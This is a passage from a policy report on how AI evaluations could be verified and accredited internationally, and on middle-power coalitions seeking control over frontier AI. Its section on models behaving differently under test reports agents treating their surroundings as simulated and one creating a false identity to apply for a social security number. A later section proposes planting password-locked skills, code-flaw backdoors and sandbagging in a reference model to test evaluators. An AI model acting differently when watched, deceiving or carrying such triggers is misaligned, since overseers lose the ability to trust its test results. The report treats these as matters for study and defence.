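The common procedures are the most advanced of the five. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It tells testers to decide beforehand what they want to measure, keep full records, and refine their instructions on only part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent, saving the rest for the final score. But the guide covers only ready-made tests that software can grade. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results, the subjects most likely to cause a dispute between governments. It also often asks testers to justify and record a choice where a Finnish chemical procedure would specify one.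 The network will turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Accreditation of AI testers has begun with commercial firms. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme, run by a subsidiary of a government agency, to accredit firms that test AI systems for customers in fields such as health care and finance. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that it would be the first in Asia. CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, accredits firms that test the security of AI systems. These schemes give a firm's customers some assurance, but they don't settle whether one government should believe another's test of a frontier model.

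The American and British institutes have tested the same unreleased model at least once, when both examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. However, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes their tests as "separate but complementary". Only the American results on biology were published, so outsiders could not compare the two institutes' findings on one of the most sensitive subjects.

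An institute with no status to lose can more easily disclose its mistakes. Singapore published its faulty first score beside the corrected one, which a laboratory at risk of suspension might have been reluctant to do. But without such a status, governments have no agreed way to tell a reliable institute from an unreliable one.

### Access depends on the developer

OPCW inspectors have a treaty right to take samples, but AI institutes have mostly relied on the access developers offer them. The joint exercises largely avoided this dependence by using models that anyone could download, so they did not test the most capable ones. With an unreleased model, the developer can decide when the test starts, how long it lasts and whether testers may switch off the safeguards.

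By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on how this should work, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, AI companies should not own the evaluators or have other significant business with them, payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluators should have full editorial control. Each company should also admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would be closer to the rule in chemical verification of using at least two laboratories.

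These conditions would help, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later withdraw their access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the state of the science, which better access alone would not resolve. California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Britain could require audits of Google DeepMind, which is based in London. A country with no leading developer could only make evaluator access a condition of selling in its market. The EU's market is large enough to make that a strong threat, but Kenya's is not.

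### A model may behave differently under test

Unlike the chemicals in a soil sample, an AI model's behaviour may change when something in its instructions suggests a test. The network's guide warns that this can happen without the model mentioning the test. In the third exercise, agents treated their surroundings as simulated at least seven times in English alone. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while advising the user to treat such simulations "responsibly and ethically". In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

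Agreement between AI institutes is less reassuring than agreement between chemical laboratories. If two laboratories independently find the same nerve agent, they are probably right. But two institutes could both find a model harmless because it behaved well in their tests, even though it would behave badly in ordinary use. Adding more institutes would help only if they used different methods and at least some of their tests were hard to distinguish from real work.

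### What a first accreditation round would need

The joint exercises showed whether institutes agreed, but not whether they were right, because nobody knew the correct result in advance. An accreditation round would need a reference model with properties that the sponsor knows but the laboratories do not. The sponsor could train an open-weight model to show a particular skill only after a password, to insert a flaw into code whenever a request names a certain company, or to give worse answers when a prompt looks like a test. The skill could concern an invented, harmless subject. Some laboratories would also receive an unmodified copy as a blank.

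The laboratories should have only remote access to the model, as they often would with an unreleased one. If they had the weights, they could compare them with the public original and see where the sponsor had changed them. The sponsor would also need to plant new properties for every round.

Scoring could start from the rule used in chemical tests, which rewards laboratories for finding and proving every planted chemical and fails them for reporting one that was never there. But even an unmodified model, unlike a chemist's blank sample, may have faults that nobody knows about, so a laboratory might report a real problem that the sponsor had not planted. The scorers should try to reproduce any unexpected finding and fail the laboratory only if they cannot.

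The rule would also have to specify how rare a behaviour the laboratories must be able to detect. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of its answers, a laboratory that collects 50 answers has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.98<sup>50</sup>). With 150 answers, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Without this requirement, laboratories with unequal computing budgets would get different grades for reasons unrelated to skill.

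Finally, someone would have to pay for the round, keep the planted properties secret and give up being tested in it. Finland's foreign ministry paid for Finnish chemists' work for years before any treaty required that work. Among the network's members, Singapore and Britain have the most experience leading joint tests, and Britain has a much larger budget than the American centre. Either could invite a Chinese laboratory, as Finland did in 1990, because a reference model built from public weights would expose no company's secrets.

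## 2025 to 2026: middle-power coalitions on AI

A country without a leading AI developer can do little on its own to make a Californian company submit to tests. In autumn 2026, some of these countries began making joint demands. Norway and Finland collected signatures for a declaration in September, and France did the same in November. Analysts had meanwhile published competing plans for middle powers, most of which depend on some form of pressure.

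### The call from Norway and Finland

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, did some of his recruiting by text message. Canada's Mark Carney agreed to join within ten minutes, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, an article in the Wall Street Journal. On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the result. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

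1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

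The leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies instead of promising laws of their own, but testing is only mandatory if someone can punish a company for skipping it. The third demand goes further than anything middle powers had jointly requested on AI before, but the word "explore" does not commit anyone to negotiate.

The signatories at the launch came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen of the 20 countries belong to the Australia Group.

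Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea and Taiwan had not signed either, so the Netherlands was the only signatory among the places the chip supply chain depends on most.

The two superpowers stayed out for different reasons. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Støre summed up President Trump's position as "the only thing that matters is beating China".

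### The Paris Call

France asked the UN Security Council to take up AI, and the council did so on 23 September. In November President Emmanuel Macron held his own talks on AI. About 50 people took part in Paris or online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

The declaration from the talks on 9 November exists in more than one version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine companies.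 Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch text includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results.

| What the signatories promised | How the text limits it |
|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No date for finishing it |
| Evaluation results in a standard format, with a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Developers will support tests by independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
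| Developers will be able to shut models down, even during training or internal use | Only operations within their control, which excludes weights that others have downloaded |
| Faster warnings about serious incidents | Signatories will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The most useful promise is probably to publish results in a standard format, because the national institutes' joint tests showed that unstated differences in method can easily change a score. The signatories also named the institutes' network as a way to make results comparable. But they set no common limit on risk and appointed nobody to check whether they keep their promises. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

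OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although their own government did not. Google and Meta stayed out, so Britain's signature does not commit Google DeepMind.

### A stability body and a UN deadline

Zeff and colleagues report that Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial rules among governments and central banks but cannot bind them, and its members include both the United States and China. The G20 group of large economies created it after the 2008 financial crisis. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, so the two ideas may complement each other.

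On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The chemical weapons talks met a UN deadline in 1992, but by then Washington and Moscow both wanted a treaty.

### A coalition that cuts off trade

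Some analysts think that middle powers should stop appealing to the superpowers and start penalizing them. The most confrontational plan is a binding agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Its proponents see no good alternative because a middle power cannot win the race to superintelligence or stop it alone. By default, they argue, it allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its independence. The winner could not ensure that independence if it lost control of its own AI.

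Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would become harsher as a country's research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on red lines beforehand and respond together, so that a superpower could not easily punish one of them alone. A country could avoid the penalties by joining a separate scheme that verified how it used its chips.

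The proposers do not expect a superpower to join early. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become a greater disadvantage, and each superpower could isolate its rival by joining first. To protect the early members, the agreement would take effect only when its members together had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population.

The September signatories show roughly how distant that is. The table uses 2025 estimates of GDP at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and of population from the UN.

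| Group | GDP (trillion dollars) | Share of world GDP | Population (millions) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries at the launch | 18.1 | 15.5% | 496 | 6.0% |
| With all 27 EU members | 29.4 | 25% | 776 | 9.4% |
| With Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as well | 37.7 | 32% | 977 | 12% |
| With India as well | 41.8 | 36% | 2,441 | 30% |
| Needed | 23.4 | 20% | 1,646 | 20% |

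The original 20 countries fall 4.5 percentage points short on GDP and 14 points short on population. Germany produces 28 per cent of their output. The group would meet the GDP condition if the whole EU counted. The Commission president signed, but her signature does not bind the member states. Rich democracies could not meet the population condition even if nearly all of them joined. They would need India to join, or a combination such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

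India seems unlikely to join a coalition to block American AI services, because it would have to give up the access to American models that its prime minister requested in June.

Even the launch figures overstate the support this coalition could expect, because signing an appeal carries almost no risk for a leader, whereas coalition members would have to cut some of their trade with the world's largest economy. GDP and population are also poor measures of leverage over AI, since a coalition could satisfy both conditions and still have nothing that an AI developer needs. The Netherlands has only 1.1 per cent of world GDP and 0.2 per cent of the population, but the most advanced chips cannot be made without Dutch machines.

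### Starting with the superpowers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a halt to AI development that would begin with the states the trade coalition hopes to win over last. The United States and China would probably lead it, and the paper compares the arrangement to wartime alliances between rivals. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

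MIRI prefers this comparison over one with nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep weapons from spreading beyond those who already have them, because its proposed halt would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. MIRI also expects that some governments and companies will want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, so members would have to make building it impossible by controlling chips and research.

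The comparison is most useful against the claim that rivals never cooperate, and is weaker evidence about whether these rivals will. The members of MIRI's historical coalitions mostly faced an enemy army, whereas governments disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous or even close. MIRI concedes that the threat may not be clear yet but expects it to become clearer.

This strategy leaves middle powers with a secondary role until the United States or China changes its position. Meanwhile, they could develop inspection methods, as Finland did for chemical weapons long before the superpowers were ready to accept a treaty.

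### Bargaining for access

Other writers assume that the race will continue and ask how middle powers can avoid ending up powerless. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, but thinks the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China. It therefore argues that allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should help, in return for the same commercial access to AI as American firms have and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres, invest in the leading developers, and use so much AI that a developer would lose a lot of money by cutting them off.

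For the bargain to work, these countries would have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington refused them access, and be willing to do it. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians will currently discuss. It would also be hard to make the threat believable, because governments that rely on American troops for their defence would be exposing themselves to the country they need protection from. Even preparing to switch might persuade Congress to tighten its control over Dutch and Japanese exports.

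The later steps Forethought proposes are more radical. Allies could demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal, and could insist that superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States crush them. Forethought also gives the best reason to doubt the second idea. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would amount to permanently handing it military and political power. An inspector would have to judge whether Americans could win a fight against their own AI, which is much harder than judging whether a training run followed the rules.

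In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urges AI safety advocates to focus on national interests instead of global governance when they advise middle powers. He argues that only two great powers will develop advanced AI, and that other countries will have little say over how they do it. He also thinks an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, because the United States has staked far more on frontier AI and China would meanwhile catch up in chipmaking. In his view, Washington therefore has little reason to agree to one.

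Leicht's preferred strategy relies on what will stay scarce as AI becomes plentiful. A model may design a drug, for example, but somebody still has to run the trials and build the factory. Leicht argues that countries that are good at such work, or that make chipmaking machines and memory, should keep foreign buyers from cheaply acquiring their companies in these fields. They should also offer data centres to American developers in exchange for a guarantee that any model on sale in the United States will also be available for sale in their country. Leicht would have countries make these deals with the developers because a treaty with Washington could collapse over an unrelated quarrel, while a developer with billions invested abroad would lobby to protect its customers.

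Leicht has also estimated the cost of a more independent option, in which allied democracies build their own frontier model. It would cost about $500 billion over four years, and every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. If the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea split the cost, they would spend about 0.35 per cent of their combined output each year. They could afford this, but Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay. They would also need about three million advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to sell. Even $125 billion a year might not be enough, since Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone.

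In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests that middle powers take a cheaper first step before deciding whether to build a frontier model. They would pool their control over chokepoints in the supply chain and use it to bargain for access to existing frontier models. This is a more limited use of trade pressure than that of the coalition against superintelligence, because members would be asking to buy American AI rather than trying to stop it.

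Chatham House, the London think tank, does not recommend one strategy for every country. It describes four ways for a middle power to gain some control over the AI it depends on:

- *Specialise* in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does in lithography. The government then has to keep the company, and Chatham House considers Google's purchase of the British start-up DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss.
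- *Align* with one superpower in return for access and investment. The United Arab Emirates has done this by joining Stargate, a large American data centre project, but an aligned country has few options if its patron's priorities change.
- *Share* the cost of computing and research with other countries and negotiate as a group, as EU members do. The EU still depends heavily on American cloud companies.
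- *Hedge* by combining several suppliers with some domestic systems, as Japan does. This takes expertise and can make every supplier suspicious.

Governments evidently do not feel they must choose one coalition. The United Arab Emirates signed the September call despite its alignment with the United States, and Japan signed the Paris declaration though it also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica group.

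A few countries might benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China by acting as brokers. Tran calls them "technological swing states" and thinks ambiguous loyalties can help them. Singapore is the obvious candidate. Burnham's G20 plan would also make Britain a broker, but China may not regard such a close American ally as neutral. Both sides must also want a deal, and the United States has so far shown little interest in one.

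### What the earlier coalitions had

| Effort | Convener | Drafters | Leverage | Was a superpower inside from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group, 1985 | Australia | Australian and other members' officials | Exports of precursors | Yes, the United States |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | The Geneva conference, under a German chairman | Australia, Germany and several other middle powers | Expertise and votes | Yes, both |
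| Biological protocol, 2001 | The treaty's members, under a Hungarian chairman | Mostly middle powers | Expertise and votes | Yes, but the United States rejected the text |
| Call of September 2026 | Norway and Finland | Norway and Finland | The EU market and Dutch machines, neither of them used | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | Presumably France and the other signatories | The same, plus Japanese machines | No, though American companies signed |

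Middle powers convened or chaired all five efforts and wrote much of the text. The efforts that produced working controls also had a superpower that wanted them. Unlike the earlier efforts, the AI coalitions lack American participation. It did not guarantee success in the biological talks, but it would give the coalitions more political weight and the kind of intelligence that Washington gave the Australia Group, which would help them find a secret data centre.

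The 1997 landmine ban is the best counterexample, since middle powers and campaigners completed it without the United States, Russia or China. But each member of that treaty could protect its own people by removing its own mines, whatever other countries did. Most signatories of the AI declarations have no frontier model to restrain. An agreement among them would do little to reduce the danger unless it changed what American and Chinese companies did.

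The Paris declaration at least included some of those companies. Chemical companies also came to Canberra in 1989 and supported a treaty, but they came with their governments. OpenAI and Anthropic can decide on their own to offer tests and incident reports, but they can continue only as long as the US government allows it.

Neither declaration is old enough to count as a failure. Judging by the Australia Group's early pace, spring 2027 would be a fair time to check whether the signatories of either have produced something officials can use, such as a shared incident form or a testing standard.

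### Retaliation, timing and defection

The United States could punish a coalition that tries to restrain it by withholding models, chips or military intelligence, or by imposing tariffs on goods unrelated to AI. Leicht thinks no clever AI policy can solve this, because the United States can apply pressure through any part of the relationship. The trade coalition proposes to spread the damage by having all members act together. Dutch control of lithography adds some protection, but ASML's most advanced machines rely on light sources developed in San Diego. Each government could stop the other's production, which may discourage both from trying, though the American economy could absorb the loss more easily.

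The threat of self-defence against AI research is more likely to weaken the coalition than to protect it. Neither superpower would believe that a group of mostly non-nuclear states was about to attack its data centres, and many governments that might accept export controls would refuse to sign a text that mentioned war.

Timing is a problem for every strategy that relies on leverage. Forethought expects the allies' bargaining power to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. The trade coalition's proposers concede that even complete isolation may not deter a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence. They therefore want governments to start early, but an agreement that needs countries with a fifth of the world's population is slow to assemble. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about eight years of formal negotiation and more than four more years to enter into force. A handful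 of countries with relevant exports could move much faster, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did in 2023, though at Washington's request.

Members may also abandon a coalition. International Policy Digest asks who in a group of middle powers would set priorities, settle disputes and enforce discipline. It notes that Italy and Hungary often act independently even within the EU, which has common institutions and courts. Washington can encourage members to leave by treating allies differently from one another, as it did in its 2025 rule on model weights. The blogger guywj also accepts that a coalition built on chokepoints might break down.

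The proposers of the trade coalition reply that agreed penalties would make each member's response predictable, and that membership would become more valuable as the group grew. Both arguments are weaker while the coalition is new, which is also when an American offer to a single member would be most tempting. A better reason to stay may be that members would gain little by leaving, since Singapore joined Pax Silica and still faced new American chip controls.
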